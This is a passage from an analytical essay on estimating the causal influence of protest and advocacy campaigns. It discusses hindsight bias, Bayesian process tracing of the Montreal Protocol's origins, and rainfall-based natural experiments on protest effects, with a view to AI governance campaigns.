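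Harrison's revised estimates measure how much protests raised the probability of success. Turning them into the historian's figure, the chance that the protests were necessary, also requires the probability of success with protests, which Harrison doesn't give. Suppose protests raised the chance of stricter ozone rules by 5 percentage points. If the rules had a 90 percent chance of passing with the protests, the chance that the protests were necessary is about 6 percent. If the rules had only a 20 percent chance of passing, the chance that the protests were necessary is 25 percent. A historian would describe those two cases very differently, although a funder might treat them alike.

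### Judging the odds after the event

All of these formulas need two inputs that nobody observes for a single historical event. In practice, someone who already knows how the case ended reads about it and estimates both inputs by judgement.

Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, tested how knowing an outcome affects people's estimates of how likely it was. Students in Israel read a 150-word passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group learned nothing about the result. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different result as the true one. Everyone then estimated how likely each result had been, based on the passage.

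| Result of the war | Average estimate by students told no result | Average estimate by students told this result |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Students thought the passage had pointed towards whichever result they believed had happened. The estimates in the right-hand column add up to about 171 percent. Fischhoff tested four events, two of them on two groups of students. The reported result seemed more likely in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

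The result students were told also affected which facts they thought mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who were told no result rated the relevance of this fact at 4.28 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.78 for those told the British had won and 4.11 for those told the Gurkhas had won. Someone writing the history of a successful campaign could easily give a well-timed petition more weight because they know the campaign succeeded.

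Trying to ignore the result hardly helped. When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they had not known what happened, they still rated the reported result an average of 9.2 points more likely than uninformed students did. Students asked to guess what the uninformed students had answered made much the same error.

By 2012 psychologists had published more than 800 papers on this effect, called hindsight bias, but attempts to repeat the original experiments have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen et al., 2021) repeated the test in which people try to ignore the result, with 890 participants, and found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda et al., 2025) ran the same test on 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled estimate of only 0.12.

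FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one successful replication and two failures. However, the two failures both added a test of depressive symptoms and reported their main result in almost the same words, so they may describe the same data. Correcting every historical estimate by subtracting 10.8 points would be unwise, because the size of the bias evidently varies and a researcher who has studied a famous campaign for months is in a different position from a student reading a paragraph.

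Changing an estimate after learning the outcome is not always a bias. Fischhoff imagines a judge who knows of four wars just like this one, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the Gurkhas win a fifth, the judge should raise the estimate of their chance of winning above 50 percent. Similarly, anyone who thought in 1996 that the biotechnology industry was too powerful to lose in Europe had good reason to reconsider by 1999.

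Hindsight could raise or lower an estimate of a campaign's influence. Suppose a researcher would have given the policy a 50 percent chance of passing with the campaign and 30 percent without it, but knowing that it passed raises the first estimate to 61 percent. The campaign's estimated effect grows from 20 to 31 points, and the chance that it was necessary grows from 40 to 51 percent. But a researcher who comes to see the policy as inevitable may raise both estimates by 11 points, to 61 and 41 percent. The effect then stays at 20 points, while the chance that the campaign was necessary falls to 33 percent. The direction probably depends on whether the researcher's explanation centres on the campaign or on something else, such as a food scare.

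### The Cuban missile crisis

Experts bring their own theories to these judgements. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) studied professional observers of world politics. A covering law is a general rule thought to explain a whole class of events, for example that nuclear weapons make leaders too cautious to fight each other. Experts who were strongly committed to such a law and preferred settled explanations were more likely to deny that an outcome they had already explained had nearly gone the other way.

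These experts could be right, since a sound theory should make some alternatives look unlikely. But the finding means that two people can read the same documents about a campaign and disagree mostly because of what they believed beforehand. Someone who thinks profit and military advantage decide which technologies go ahead will tend to look for an economic reason why GM approvals stopped and give protest little credit, while an activist may credit the protests and give little weight to economic causes.

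Estimates also depend on how a researcher asks the question. In one experiment, Tetlock and Lebow had experts judge how the chances of different endings to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 changed from day to day. When the experts treated the more violent endings as a single possibility, their chances for peace and for violence added up to only slightly more than 100 percent. When they separately judged narrower violent endings, such as fighting confined to the Caribbean and fighting that spread beyond it, the total was well above 100 percent. Spelling out the ways that war could have started made war seem more likely, although the evidence was the same.

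Imagining alternatives is a natural remedy for hindsight, but this result suggests that it can overshoot. It also gives anyone who estimates a campaign's influence a way to get almost any answer, even without meaning to. Suppose a researcher thinks Europe had a 60 percent chance of halting GM approvals with the protests and 30 percent without them, a rise of 30 points. The researcher then lists ways it could have happened without protests:

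- Panic over beef alone: 15 percent
- Green ministers blocking approvals: 15 percent
- National bans spreading from country to country: 15 percent
- A dispute over labelling that stalled everything: 10 percent

These add up to 55 percent, which leaves protest only 5 points. If the researcher had instead listed ways approvals could have continued, such as industry lobbying or a threat of trade sanctions, the chance of a halt without protests might have fallen to 15 percent, leaving protest 45 points.

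One safeguard is to list both kinds of possibility and make the list add up to 100 percent. This keeps the total from growing as the researcher thinks of more possibilities, though it doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

### Whether rough numbers are worth having

With inputs this weak, it would be reasonable to give up on percentages and write that protest "played a role". Fischhoff asks who could disprove a claim that the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s was zero, 7 percent or 98.6 percent. We know only that it wasn't 100 percent. Harrison's estimates are just as hard to disprove.

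Still, a description in words would be even less clear. Harrison is "confident that protests had a key counterfactual impact" on GM crops, which many readers would take to mean that the halt would almost certainly not have happened without them. The estimate of 30–50 percent is much more modest, and a reader who thinks the true figure is 10 percent can tell that they disagree with it. Harrison had also written down a definition, so Heitzig could find the mistake in it, which would not have been possible with a phrase like "played a role".

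Readers can also use numbers to check whether an author's claims fit together. Harrison thinks protest raised the chance of Reagan's turn towards arms control by 20–40 percentage points and the chance of the later treaties by 5–15. If we take the middle of each range and assume that protest affected the treaties only by changing Reagan's position, his turn must have raised the chance of the treaties by about 33 points, since 30 percent of 33 is about 10. Readers who think Gorbachev would have reached a deal with almost any president can object that 33 is too high, while those who think protest in Western Europe mattered more can reject the assumption that everything went through Reagan.

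The main danger is that people will repeat a number without its caveats. In December 2023 another reader, Mikhail Samin, copied Harrison's whole list of percentages into a comment without the definition. Harrison had described the research as shallow and the influence as uncertain, but a reader can't tell from "30–60%" how much research went into it.

#### Making the estimates more trustworthy

Several people should estimate the campaign's influence in each case before seeing one another's answers. The group should include people with opposing theories, such as someone who doubts that protest works. Averaging their estimates will reduce the effect of individual quirks, but not of errors they all share, such as those from a memoir everyone has read.

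For obscure cases, researchers could use estimators who don't know the outcome, like Fischhoff's uninformed group. They could give them a file on a local planning dispute, with the names removed and the record ending a month before the decision, and ask for the chance that the council would refuse permission. This wouldn't work for the Montreal Protocol, because any competent estimator would recognise it.

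Estimators should also give both probabilities, not just the difference, so that readers can work out the historian's figure as well as the funder's. They should also explain where they started. For an American lobbying campaign, they could start from Baumgartner's random sample, in which about 40 percent of campaigns saw some change in policy. Someone who thinks a strict AI law had an 80 percent chance would then need to explain why it was twice as likely to succeed as an ordinary request.

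The best protection against hindsight bias is to record forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. In another study that Fischhoff describes, people estimated the chances of various events just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to remember their estimates. They recalled giving higher chances than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower chances to those they believed had not. Events they had thought very unlikely happened more often than their estimates implied, but the estimates they remembered showed almost none of this error. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff warns that seeing the past as free of surprises portends many surprises in the future.

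AI campaigners could start recording forecasts now. Before paying for a campaign in the next Congress, a funder could ask ten people to estimate the chance that a federal law requiring approval of advanced models will pass by the end of 2028, with and without the grant. One result would show little about the forecasters' skill. But if they gave each of 50 funded bills about a 20 percent chance, roughly ten should pass if the forecasts are accurate.

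Even then, the funder could check only half of each forecast, because nobody can see how a funded campaign would have gone without its grant. A funder with more good applicants than money could fix this by choosing among similar ones at random and tracking those it turned down. That might be practical for local campaigns, since many disputes are similar, but hardly for a treaty.

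## Testing rival explanations inside one case

Defenders of case studies argue that evidence from within one case can test rival explanations, just as a detective can solve a murder without a sample of similar ones. Fingerprints, train tickets and witnesses can clear some suspects and incriminate others. Similarly, a treaty is only one outcome, but the people who fought over it leave hundreds of dated letters, speeches, drafts and announcements, and each can count for or against an explanation. Researchers call this method process tracing. It is the best reply to the charge that one case proves nothing, because it replaces an overall impression of what mattered with many smaller judgements that other people can check.

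### Four kinds of test

How much a piece of evidence is worth depends on how sure we are that it would exist if the explanation were right, and on how easily it could exist anyway. Van Evera (1997), in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, uses these two questions to distinguish four tests, which a criminal case can illustrate:

| Test | Example | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
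|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | Was the suspect in the state that day? | The suspect could be guilty | The suspect is innocent |
| Smoking gun | Did anyone see the suspect holding a smoking gun just after the shot? | The suspect is almost certainly guilty | Little changes |
| Doubly decisive | Does the suspect's face match the robber's on the bank's camera? | The suspect is guilty | The suspect is innocent |
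| Straw in the wind | Did the suspect need money? | Guilt is slightly more likely | Guilt is slightly less likely |

For a campaign, the most useful hoop test is usually whether it came before the decision. The open letter against the SPICE experiment failed this test because it came out after the postponement. A smoking gun might be a private note from the day of the decision in which a minister wrote that the government must act before more shops join a boycott.

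People can agree about the evidence and still disagree about which kind of test it provides. Some historians think American leaders conspired to start the 1898 war with Spain so they could seize the Philippines. No such plot appears in the leaders' diaries, their letters or the official files. Critics treat this as a failed hoop test. Believers reply that good conspirators write nothing down, which would make the lack of records only a straw in the wind. Van Evera therefore wants researchers to explain how certain and how distinctive each prediction is. The same dispute can arise over campaigns. A lack of archival records is weaker evidence against the influence of a discreet adviser than against that of a boycott, which needs publicity to work.

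### Weighing the evidence

Most evidence falls somewhere between these types. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, drop the labels and ask how much likelier the evidence is under one explanation than under another. They put the answer into Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if A is right ÷ chance of the evidence if B is right)

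Suppose a researcher thinks two explanations, A and B, are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. The researcher then finds a memo that had a 60 percent chance of existing if A is right and 20 percent if B is right. The odds become 3 to 1 in favour of A. If nothing else could explain the outcome, the probability of A is now 75 percent.

The calculation requires a specific rival explanation. If police find a suspect's glove beside a body, the glove is strong evidence against the suspect when the only other possible killer is a stranger, but much weaker evidence when the alternative is a bitter former spouse who could have taken the glove and planted it. How likely the glove would be if the suspect were innocent depends on who else might be guilty. The explanations also have to exclude one another. If two motives could both have mattered, the list has to include "mainly the first", "mainly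 the second" and "both about equally" as separate explanations.

Fairfield and Charman tried the method on Fairfield's own research into Chile, where the right-wing opposition accepted the end of a tax break for the rich in 2005. Fairfield's explanation was that, during an election campaign, the president had publicly challenged the opposition to prove its concern about inequality. One rival explanation was that Chile's party system encourages cooperation. Another was that the opposition's wealthy supporters had less to lose because fewer of their assets still qualified for the tax break.

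People in the governing coalition said they had considered the same reform several times and always dropped it because the right would resist. Fairfield and Charman judged this testimony about 1,000 times likelier if the president's challenge explained the reform than if the party system did, because the party system had not changed. But they judged it only about twice as likely as it would be if the reform happened because the supporters' assets had shrunk, leaving them less to lose. The former president and a finance official also credited the challenge in interviews, which multiplied the odds by another 10 against each rival. Starting from even odds, the two pieces of evidence favour the challenge by 10,000 to 1 over the party system but by only 20 to 1 over the shrinking assets, which makes the shrinking assets the stronger rival for a sceptic to defend.

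Another of their rules is to treat an interview as evidence that someone said something, not that what they said is true. A former president has some reason to claim credit whichever explanation is true, so the ratio for the interviews should have been much smaller than 1,000.

None of these figures is a measurement, and Fairfield and Charman warn that numbers can make a vague judgement look precise. Their full analysis of this one reform was also longer than Fairfield's original article, which covered three other cases as well. They think the method is most valuable for pinpointing where two scholars disagree. Andrew Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, argues that its logic also helps researchers who prefer not to use numbers. Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2016), in *Process Tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, apply it to programmes' claims to have contributed to a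 result, the kind of claim campaign groups usually make to their funders.

### Four explanations of the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is a good test of the method because supporters of every route cite it. Pielke writes in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that historians and policy analysts may have argued more about its lessons than about those of any other environmental agreement.

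The treaty limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. In Montreal, governments agreed to halve production by 2000. Less than three years later, in London, they agreed to end it by the same date. Most of the main dates are in Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), *There's Money in the Air*:

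| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1975 | Johnson Wax stops using CFCs in its spray cans; Oregon bans CFC aerosols |
| 1978 | A federal ban covers most CFC aerosols in the United States |
| Early 1980s | New reports predict less ozone loss; DuPont stops paying for research on substitutes |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole |
| September 1986 | DuPont supports international limits |
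| 3 November 1986 | The US State Department sets out its principles for a treaty |
| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol |
| March 1988 | A scientific panel finds ozone loss over the northern hemisphere; DuPont says it will stop making CFCs |
| June 1990 | Governments strengthen the treaty in London |

Each explanation implies that researchers should find particular things in the record, in a particular order:

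| Explanation | What there should be | When |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists and officials persuaded governments | Expert advice that changed official or company positions | Before September and November 1986 |
| Boycotts and environmental groups forced change | Lost sales, then reversals by companies and ministers | Before each reversal |
| Producers wanted to sell substitutes | Company plans to profit from limits, then lobbying for them | Before the American position |
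| The United States gained even by acting alone | A favourable comparison of costs and benefits that officials had read | Before the American position |

#### DuPont's change of position

DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs in the mid-1970s. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that it came to support limits on CFCs because it could profit from them. By the 1980s the industry had too many factories, and CFC prices had not risen in real terms for over a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, with few competitors able to make them. But customers would not pay that much while they could still buy CFCs.

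DuPont's announcement came about two months before the State Department's principles, so this explanation passes the hoop test, but one popular version of it does not. *What does it take to ban a thing?*, a post on lessons for AI, quotes an account in which American business interests opposed a ban until DuPont had developed alternatives in 1986. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, reports that DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and did not revive the research until 1986. Even in 1988, nobody expected commercial production of a leading substitute for refrigeration before 1993, so DuPont was counting on products it did not yet have.

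Profit also does not explain how strict the treaty was. DuPont's internal study recommended holding production at its existing level, and in 1987 the company still argued that the science did not justify an immediate cut. It accepted the treaty's 50 percent reduction because it expected American regulators to impose stricter rules otherwise.

A smoking gun for the profit motive would be a memo from mid-1986 that compared future earnings from substitutes with those from CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe quote no such memo. DuPont's managers insisted that they had followed the science, and one told Congress that nobody had discussed money during the week in March 1988 when the company decided to give up CFCs. A company witness would probably have said this whatever the real reason for the decision, so the testimony barely changes the odds that profit was the motive.

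#### Scientists and officials

Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, credits the ban to a network of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers. They gathered evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and had their greatest effect by influencing the United States and DuPont.

The dates fit this account well. About 150 scientists worked on an international assessment of the ozone layer that began in 1984. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, used similar models and found that growing CFC production would deplete ozone under almost every scenario they tried. Senior managers accepted the study's conclusion that production should stop growing, and the public announcement came in September.

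This is strong evidence that scientific advice was part of the process. It is much weaker evidence against the profit motive, because a company that hoped to sell substitutes would have welcomed the same advice. Steed also believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first.

It is also hard to decide who belonged to the network. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of Haas's network, lists Molina and Rowland alongside Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, and John Negroponte, an assistant secretary of state. If the officials in charge of the negotiations count as members, the network was bound to be close to the decision, so finding it there does not test Haas's explanation. It would be fairer to count only people who argued for limits before they had any power over the policy, and then ask whom they persuaded.

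#### American gains from acting alone

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2007 that the Montreal Protocol was worth it for the United States even if no other country complied, and that the US government supported the treaty because it compared the domestic costs and benefits. *AI Safety Fundamentals' Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* reprints part of the argument. Harrison puts the American benefits at roughly $3.5 trillion, including millions of skin cancer deaths avoided, and the costs at $21 billion.

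A researcher has to know when officials saw these figures before using them as an explanation. A calculation from early 1987 could have helped to keep the American position in place but not to create it, and one from 1988 could only show that the treaty had been a good bargain.

The United States sometimes acted alone. It banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and President George H. W. Bush later moved the American phase-out up to the end of 1995. But the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980 and did not adopt them. Reports from the National Academy of Sciences soon cut the predicted ozone loss from more than 10 percent to between 2 and 4 percent, and the Reagan administration was unsympathetic to more regulation. The expected gains therefore depended on the science of the day, and acting on them required willing officials. DuPont also had a reason to prefer a treaty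 to American rules alone, because it wanted assurance that European producers would not gain an advantage.

#### Boycotts and environmental groups

The best evidence for crediting campaigners comes from the 1970s. After environmental groups publicised Molina and Rowland's theory, American shoppers began to avoid CFC sprays. Johnson Wax, which *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion* ranks as the country's fifth-largest producer of spray cans, gave up CFCs in 1975, and other large companies followed. Maxwell and Briscoe write that the market moved faster than the political system and put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. *Lessons from Ozone*, an essay that credits the treaty's design, denies that the ozone story is about consumers making better choices, which is hard to reconcile with American shoppers' move away from CFC sprays.

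The early campaign may also have contributed to the 1987 treaty in a way nobody planned. The collapse in aerosol sales left American producers with spare capacity and low prices, which later made substitutes look more attractive. But DuPont resisted further regulation for years afterwards, and public interest faded once the sprays were gone. Environmental groups called for immediate cuts again in the spring of 1986, a few months before DuPont changed its position. Campaigning therefore passes the hoop test for 1987, but science and profit pass it too, so the test can't distinguish among the three explanations.

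#### The ozone hole

In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica was about 40 percent lower than in the 1960s. Harrison calls the discovery crucial for getting the attention of the public and policymakers. Benedick gives it a smaller role in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), a statement to the US Senate. He recalls that during the negotiations most scientists considered the ozone hole an anomaly, because their models had not predicted it and it might have had a natural cause. Maxwell and Briscoe think the discovery triggered political action even though the science was unsettled.

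These accounts are compatible, since a discovery can frighten voters without entering the negotiators' technical arguments. The dates rule out the claim that governments started working on a treaty because of the hole. They had opened the Vienna Convention, a general agreement on protecting the ozone layer, for signature in March 1985, two months before the British scientists published. But that convention set no limits on production, and the deadlock over limits ended only after the discovery. A researcher could test whether the hole changed officials' minds by comparing how they described the danger in private before May 1985 and soon afterwards.

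### Why 1990 may need a different answer

Falkner studies the later revisions separately because the 1987 treaty was only a partial solution, and much had changed by the time governments met in London.

In 1987 the case against CFCs still rested on theory. Benedick told the Senate that thirty years of measurements had shown no meaningful ozone loss over the middle latitudes. Proof came only after the treaty restricting CFCs was signed that year. The first results from an Antarctic expedition appeared about two weeks later, and in March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had already thinned over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Within a week, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. That timing is hard to explain without the report, although DuPont had been moving towards substitutes since 1986, and the report may have affected when it stopped more than whether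 it would. The treaty is therefore better evidence than DuPont's decision that experts can win a restriction before anyone has measured the harm.

The companies had also changed position. Atochem, a French producer, opposed the treaty until the end of the 1987 talks, and Benedick recalled that his team found an official European negotiating instruction on Atochem's letterhead. That is close to smoking-gun evidence of corporate influence, but the influence was against the treaty. By 1990 the large producers were competing to sell substitutes. Falkner argues that their research determined how quickly the treaty was revised, because governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves and had to rely on companies to learn what was feasible. Some customers moved faster than DuPont wanted. Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning, or stopped cleaning their circuit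 boards, instead of waiting for a new chemical.

Harrison thinks the British boycott of products containing CFCs, which Friends of the Earth urged, helped turn the British aerosol industry in favour of regulation, and that this made the stricter 1990 revision of the treaty easier to reach. Harrison admits that changing profits could explain the industry's reversal instead. Knowing the month of the reversal would help test the rival explanations. If the industry reversed before the Antarctic results of autumn 1987, those results can't have been the reason. If it reversed after March 1988, the boycott and the panel's report would both fit the timing.

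The industry should also have changed its position before the government did. Haas cites press reports from October 1988 that Margaret Thatcher's party was planning a "green bill", and from March 1989 that twelve European countries would ban the chemicals. A boycott in the winter of 1987–88 would have had time to influence both, but so would the scientific report. Minutes in which British ministers discussed the aerosol industry's reversal would be far better evidence than the order of events.

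The order of events counts against two popular explanations. Greenpeace's engineers built a refrigerator without CFCs in 1992, too late to have helped with either agreement. *Lessons from Ozone* gives the most credit to a fund that helped poorer countries switch away from CFCs. Governments only agreed to create the fund at the London meeting, so it can help explain why developing countries accepted the stronger treaty, but not why anyone signed in 1987.

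### An update with invented numbers

Suppose that exactly one of the four explanations was the main reason for the American position in 1986 and 1987, and that each starts with a probability of 25 percent. Now take two facts. DuPont declared its support for limits before the State Department set out its principles, and the EPA pressed for a complete phase-out within a decade when DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years. The likelihoods in the middle columns are invented:

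| Explanation | Before | Chance that DuPont moves first | Chance that the EPA wants faster cuts | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists and officials | 25% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 35% |
| Boycotts and environmental groups | 25% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 15% |
| Producers' profits | 25% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 24% |
| American gains | 25% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 26% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two chances in its row, divided by the sum of those products for all four rows. For scientists and officials that is 0.24 ÷ 0.68. The odds favouring this explanation over producers' profits rise from even to 1.5 to 1, because DuPont's early move favours profits by 8 to 3 but the EPA's impatience favours scientists and officials by 4 to 1.

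The scientists' lead is small and depends on numbers that people could reasonably dispute. Haas thinks the scientists worked partly through DuPont. Someone who agrees would be less surprised that DuPont moved first and might replace 0.3 with 0.5, which raises the scientists' share to 48 percent. The disagreement is then about one number, and the two sides could look for evidence of what DuPont's scientists told its managers.

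#### Counting the same source twice

The next piece of evidence is Benedick's statement that science was the indispensable element in the treaty's success. He might have had an 80 percent chance of saying so if scientists and officials were the main reason, and a 40 percent chance under any other explanation. The probability that they were the main reason would then rise from 35 to 52 percent. If the researcher then finds that Haas reached a similar conclusion and applies the same two-to-one ratio, it rises to 69 percent.

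But Haas used State Department files and cited Benedick's book, articles and testimony to Congress. Someone who already knows what Benedick thought should not be very surprised to find a similar view in Haas, whichever explanation is right. This holds even though Haas wrote thirteen years before Benedick spoke to the Senate. Fairfield and Charman's rule is to ask how likely each new piece of evidence is, given the evidence already counted. Haas also conducted more than 35 interviews in several countries, so the article does add some evidence. If the new material favours the scientists by 1.2 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, their share ends at 57 percent.

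#### An explanation missing from the list

Maxwell and Briscoe favor a fifth explanation. They think political pressure, science and profit were all necessary. On this view, substitutes could not compete until the threat of regulation gave them a market. Suppose this combined explanation gives a 0.7 chance that DuPont moves first and a 0.8 chance that the EPA wants faster cuts. Fairfield and Charman advise starting again whenever a new rival appears, so all five explanations begin at 20 percent. The combined explanation finishes at 45 percent, and the one crediting scientists and officials finishes at 19 percent, down from 35 when there were only four.

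The original shares would have added up to 100 percent in any case, so the total could not show that an explanation was missing. The one hint was that even under the best of the four explanations, the two facts had only a 24 percent chance of occurring together. A researcher who sees this should look for another explanation. It has to be specific, because an explanation that would fit any sequence of events gets no support from the sequence that occurred.

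### From one treaty to a success rate

The dates are more useful for eliminating explanations of the Montreal Protocol than for ranking those that remain. The remaining explanations for the 1987 agreement look more like steps in one process than rivals. Campaigners helped to end CFC sprays in the United States, the loss of that market hurt DuPont's profits, scientists showed that growth in other uses was dangerous, and the prospect of strict American rules made DuPont prefer a treaty. The evidence for that order is good, but it doesn't show how much each step contributed to the agreement.

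Even if one explanation clearly fit the case best, we would still know little about how often the process it describes works, just as we can't learn from the Saami Council's letter whether most open letters succeed. New archives might make us 95 percent sure that scientists and officials were the main reason for the American position, but we could be just as sure whether expert networks succeeded in half the disputes they joined or in only one out of fifty.

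Applying Bayes' rule to one case can't show how often expert networks change policy. Someone who already knew that rate could use it to set the starting odds for Montreal, instead of giving every explanation 25 percent.

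## Whether a finding carries over to another risk

Evidence that a route worked in one case does not establish that it will work in another. A drug trial can show that a treatment helps adults without showing that it helps children. Even if we knew exactly how much protest contributed to the INF Treaty, we would still need a reason to expect it to contribute as much to a treaty on AI.

The difference is easiest to see when there is good evidence about the original case. Some of the best evidence on the effects of protest comes from studies that use variation in the weather.

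### Protests on rainy days

People protest mostly where the cause is already popular, so we can't tell what protests achieved just by comparing places with and without them. Rain, however, keeps people at home whatever their politics. If it rains on one town's rally but not on another's, and the towns are otherwise alike, a later difference in how they vote is probably due to the difference in rally size. Researchers call this a natural experiment because chance, rather than a researcher, determines which town has the smaller rally.

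Madestam, Shoag and colleagues applied the idea to the Tea Party, a conservative American movement against taxes and big government, in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013). On 15 April 2009, the deadline for tax returns, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended more than 500 rallies. They counted a county as rainy if at least a tenth of an inch fell that day, and allowed for how likely rain was there in April, since wet regions may differ politically from dry ones.

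In the 2010 House elections, the share of the population that voted Republican averaged about 15 percent, and it was 1.04 percentage points lower in rainy counties. The Republican share of the votes cast was 1.55 points lower. The Democratic vote hardly changed, which suggests that the rallies mainly brought out extra Republican voters.

By these estimates, rain in a county of 100,000 people kept about 83 people away from the rally and reduced the Republican vote by about 1,040, or more than 12 votes for each person who stayed away. Madestam and colleagues think the effect was so large because rallies helped to start local groups that kept working until the election. Counties that stayed dry later had more Tea Party organisers and gave more money, and their rallies in 2010 were about twice as large as they would otherwise have been.

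#### Dickens's review

Dickens (2025), in *Do Protests Work?*, looked for every natural experiment on what protests achieve outside the laboratory and found five:

| Protests | Main result | Use in the pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | Protest raised the Republican vote | Included |
| Women's March, 2017 | Protest raised the vote for female candidates | Included |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Protest seemed to raise the Democratic vote | Dropped after failing a check |
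| Earth Day, 1970 | Support for environmental spending was higher, and birth defects rarer, where it had stayed dry | Left out for lack of comparable figures |
| Violent protests of the 1960s | Protest lost about 5.6 points of the vote among white voters | Left out for lack of comparable figures |

The check uses placebo dates, which are days without a protest. If rain on those days also predicts the later vote, something other than protest must explain the pattern. In the Tea Party study, rain on almost none of the 627 placebo dates had as large an apparent effect as rain on the day of the rallies.

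The Black Lives Matter study tested nine placebo periods, and six showed statistically significant effects. Rain about a month before the protests began seemed to matter nearly as much as rain during them. The study suggests this happened because a wet April often precedes a wet June. Dickens was not convinced, because the same pattern should then have affected the other studies, and he dropped the result.

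That left two studies for his main estimate. For every extra 0.1 percent of the population that protested, the vote share of the candidates the protesters favoured rose by about 1.2 percentage points. The separate estimates were 1.9 points for the Tea Party and 1.0 for the Women's March. The Women's March estimate is less reliable, because rain alone did not predict how many people marched, and the researchers used a statistical procedure to pick a combination of weather measures that did.

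Unpublished studies that found no effect could lower the estimate. When Dickens added two imaginary studies of this kind, it fell to about 0.6 points, a result that chance could plausibly explain. Dropping the Black Lives Matter study raised the estimate from about 0.8 points to 1.2. He had a good reason to drop it and published both figures, but he had not settled on his method in advance.

Dickens is 90 percent confident that protests work in certain contexts. He told a reader that he was only about 75 percent confident in the pooled analysis, and that much of the rest of his confidence came from weaker evidence. He disclosed that he had donated to PauseAI US in 2024 and would prefer to find that protests work.

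#### Criticism of the method

The method assumes that rain affects votes only through the protest. Mellon (2025), in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, doubts this because researchers have used weather to study the effects of so many different things that it can't be acting through only one of them. Mellon reviewed 289 studies and listed 194 possible violations of the assumption. Mellon estimates that these violations could often be large enough to overturn the published results.

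Placebo dates address much of this criticism. If rain changed votes by lowering people's incomes or spoiling their mood, rain on other April days should have done so too. But the placebo dates can't rule out an effect specific to the day of the protest. Madestam and colleagues acknowledge that rain may have reduced news coverage of the rallies directly, as well as by reducing attendance. Newspapers in rainy areas ran about one fewer article each on the Tea Party that week. If rain did reduce coverage directly, the rallies would still have affected the vote, but the estimate of 12 votes per protester would be too high.

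Rain also falls on neighbouring counties together, so the 2,758 counties in the Tea Party study amount to far fewer than 2,758 independent tests. PoliSciData's *Historical Weather Reveals Bigger Uncertainty in Rainfall's Effect on Turnout* describes how researchers used 73 years of weather to recheck a well-known study of rain on election days, and says that the usual calculations may understate the uncertainty. The Tea Party study includes a similar check using placebo dates, which suggests that its own margin of error is slightly too small.

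The study is still good evidence that the Tea Party rallies won votes. How many votes they won is much less certain.

### From votes to a law or a treaty

Winning votes is only one step towards changing a law. Madestam and colleagues also found that in 2010, members of Congress from districts where the rallies had stayed dry took the conservative side on about one more of the 24 votes that a conservative group used to score them. But the researchers caution that many bills would have passed anyway.

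Dickens was checking a review of protest research by Social Change Lab, which had only low confidence that protest movements can influence policy. Dickens writes that none of the natural experiments tested this claim, although the Tea Party figures on votes in Congress come close to testing it.

In the United States, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, so winning a few more seats may not be enough. At least one other government also has to agree, and a study that uses rainfall to estimate the effects of American protests can't show how China's leaders would respond to them.

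Much of a technical safety law's effect depends on details that few voters see, such as who may test a model and what happens if it fails. A legislator who wants to satisfy protesters can therefore vote for a bill with an impressive title and weak requirements. Protest could make a law more likely to pass without making it stricter.

The rain studies also measure the effect of protesters who turn out only when it's dry. Adding a casual supporter to a rally of 800 may have a very different effect from adding a committed activist to a protest of 20.

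Studies that compare one county with another can also miss effects, because any influence that reached every county equally does not show up in the results. For example, a small protest outside an AI company's office may be meant to attract national news coverage, and a comparison of counties could not detect whether it worked.

Holly Elmore, who organises protests through PauseAI US, told Dickens that she would not have given the studies much weight whether they found a large effect or almost none. She thinks protests also build commitment among supporters and widen the range of ideas people will discuss. Her position is reasonable, given what the studies leave out. But if a finding of no effect would not have counted against her protests, the favourable finding can't support them much.

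### Choosing the technologies to compare with AI

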